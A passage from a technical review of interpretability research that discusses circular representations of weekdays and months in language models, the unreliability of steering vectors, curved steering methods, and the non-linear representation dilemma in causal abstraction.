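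Both results can therefore be correct. The smooth change shows that the model can turn intermediate points near its output into intermediate probabilities, but it doesn't show that the day the model names varies continuously. Gupta and colleagues tested uncertainty at the end of a sentence rather than just before an answer, so it is less clear whether a model unsure of its answer naturally produces those intermediate points. Weekdays are also an unusually discrete concept, and a continuous one such as colour might behave differently.

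The dispute doesn't count against a linear action of the weekdays' own symmetry group. That group has seven elements, all generated by the shift by one day, and the matrix for this shift only has to move each day's point to the next day's. The points in between would matter only if the group included shifts by fractions of a day.

Evidence from natural text suggests that a single matrix could shift the weekday in many contexts, as long as it leaves the part of the activation that comes from the context unchanged. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts from web pages that ended in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. Changing the preceding text mostly moved all seven activations together and kept their arrangement. Subtracting the average of the seven reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius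 apart.

### Circles that the model does not compute with

Even when a model represents a concept as a perfect circle, it may not use the circle in its calculations. *Arithmetic in the wild* (Feucht et al., 2026), cited by Gupta and colleagues, found that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. To find the month five months after November, the model would compute 11 + 5 = 16 and then convert 16 to April. The clock method described earlier would instead rotate a point around the circle.

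This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed the model's answer by changing a point on the circle. The model can use the circle to represent the day or month named in the question and use another mechanism to do the addition.

### When adding a vector is unreliable

To steer a model, researchers often add the average difference between its activations on examples with and without some behaviour. Braun (2025) studied this method in Llama 2 7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). Earlier work had found that such vectors help on average but have little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others.

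Behaviours could be steered more reliably when the differences between paired training examples agreed in direction and when the examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. If two pairs differ by (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1), the average difference is (0, 0.1), nearly perpendicular to both. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but differences can also disagree because the training pairs are noisy or because one label covers several unrelated behaviours.

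When a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, the vector from each day to the next points in a different direction. These seven vectors form a closed loop and sum to zero, so the average steering vector for "one day later" is zero, even though a single rotation matrix moves every day to the next. A fixed vector can still move Tuesday to Friday, but the same vector doesn't move Wednesday to Saturday.

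The route from one day to another also matters. Suppose the days form a regular heptagon with radius 1. The straight line from Tuesday to Friday passes within 0.22 of the centre, and Wednesday and Thursday are each the nearest day, by angle, for only 14% of its length. On the curved route, each is the nearest for 33%. Wurgaft and colleagues saw the effect in Llama, where the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours on straight paths. Near the middle of some of these paths, the combined probability of unrelated words exceeded that of any single day.

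They also compared distances between activations with distances between the model's output distributions. For questions about people's ages, the correlation was 0.999 when they measured along the fitted curve and 0.36 when they measured in a straight line. For months, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53. These figures also come from layer 28, so they may not hold in earlier layers.

### Curved alternatives

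The method of Wurgaft and colleagues needs labelled values, such as the seven days of the week, to fit its curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes a version that learns the curved surface from unlabelled data. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) apply the same general idea to behaviours with no obvious order, such as seeking power. Their method represents each activation by its entries and by products of two or three entries, finds the main directions of variation in that larger space, and adds a steering vector there. It then estimates which ordinary activation corresponds to the result. The same steering vector can therefore move different activations in different directions.

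Raval and colleagues argue that activation space must be curved because distances along a learned surface differ from straight-line distances. The ratio they report is hard to interpret because it divides a distance in activation space by a distance between compressed codes. Even a flat surface would have a ratio of 2 if activations were twice as far apart as their codes.

The steering results are more direct, and they are mixed. Raval and colleagues describe the curved method as consistently better, but it won 10 of the 16 comparisons in their main table, lost five and tied one. The largest differences went both ways:

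| Model and target | Straight steering | Curved steering |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, accepting correction (rise in probability) | 2.1% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, power-seeking (rise in probability) | 16% | 47% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, rudeness (rise in score out of 100) | 61.0 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, rudeness (rise in score out of 100) | 85.7 | 26.1 |

On Phi-3.5-mini, straight steering changed the probability by less than 3 percentage points for all four multiple-choice behaviours, so some of curved steering's advantage there may come from a weak baseline. Both models are small (fewer than 4 billion parameters). In artificial data where Raval and colleagues could control the curvature, the two methods did about equally well on nearly flat surfaces, and curved steering outperformed straight steering as curvature increased. Curved steering therefore seems worth trying where there is independent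 evidence of curvature, but it isn't a general replacement for adding a vector.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

If some features aren't linear, researchers could use non-linear maps to find them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that placing no limit on these maps causes problems for causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

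A sentence such as "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a book to" should continue with "Ann". An algorithm for completing such sentences could first work out whether the names appear in the order Ann, Bob, Bob or Ann, Bob, Ann, and then choose the answer. To test for this intermediate step, researchers apply an invertible map to a layer's activation and assign some of the resulting coordinates to the order of the names. They then copy these coordinates from one sentence's activation into another's. If the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts, the network matches the algorithm.

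Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under a few further conditions. The main condition is that different inputs have different activations in every layer. The map can then work like a large lookup table that identifies each input from its activation and puts the values the algorithm uses into the chosen coordinates.

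In the paper's experiments, such maps could be learned even for networks that couldn't do the task. With an eight-layer non-linear map, the algorithm for names matched a 410-million-parameter language model almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before training began. The model only started to get the answers right after about 3,000 training steps. A linear map came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

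This supports restricting the method to linear maps more than it supports the claim that networks represent features linearly. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to take the linear result as support for linear representations but say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

Another way to restrict a non-linear map is to test it on new kinds of input. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the non-linear map scored low, as we would expect from a lookup table. Researchers can also fix the map's form in advance. The onion intervention, for example, can only add token vectors at scales that follow a simple formula. When Csordás and colleagues removed most of the formula's dependence on position, accuracy fell to 21%. But the intervention also works on networks that have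 linear subspaces, so even a narrow form can match more than one code.

### Is a linear group action a workable restriction?

The maps in causal abstraction connect activations to the steps of an algorithm, whereas the extended hypothesis restricts ρ(g), which maps an input's activation to that of its transformed version. The same matrix ρ(g) must work for every image, and a network can fail to meet this requirement, as with the squared outputs described earlier.

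The restriction disappears if we first allow any invertible change of coordinates. For any finite set of images without rotational symmetry, and any network that gives every rotated version of every image its own activation, we can number the images and choose coordinates that place the four versions of image n in a plane, 90° apart and at distance n from the centre. Rotating any image by a quarter-turn then corresponds to rotating the plane by a quarter-turn. Even an untrained network would pass the test, because the new coordinates store each image's identity as a magnitude, much as an onion code stores position.

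Requiring a group action to be linear is therefore a useful restriction only if we also limit the choice of coordinates. The affine coordinate changes that Yao and colleagues consider are safe because they always turn an affine map into another affine map. Under that limit, the test rejects even well-organised codes, such as the squared outputs and the toy onion code.

Finding a matrix that predicts how a symmetry transformation changes a network's activations is weak evidence that the network has learned anything. A quarter-turn reorders an image's pixels, so a matrix P can represent it. If an untrained layer multiplies the pixels by a random invertible matrix W, then WPW⁻¹ gives the exact effect of the quarter-turn on the layer's activations. A fair test would also fit matrices to an untrained copy of the network, to measure how much of the linear behaviour comes from the architecture and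 the pixels alone.
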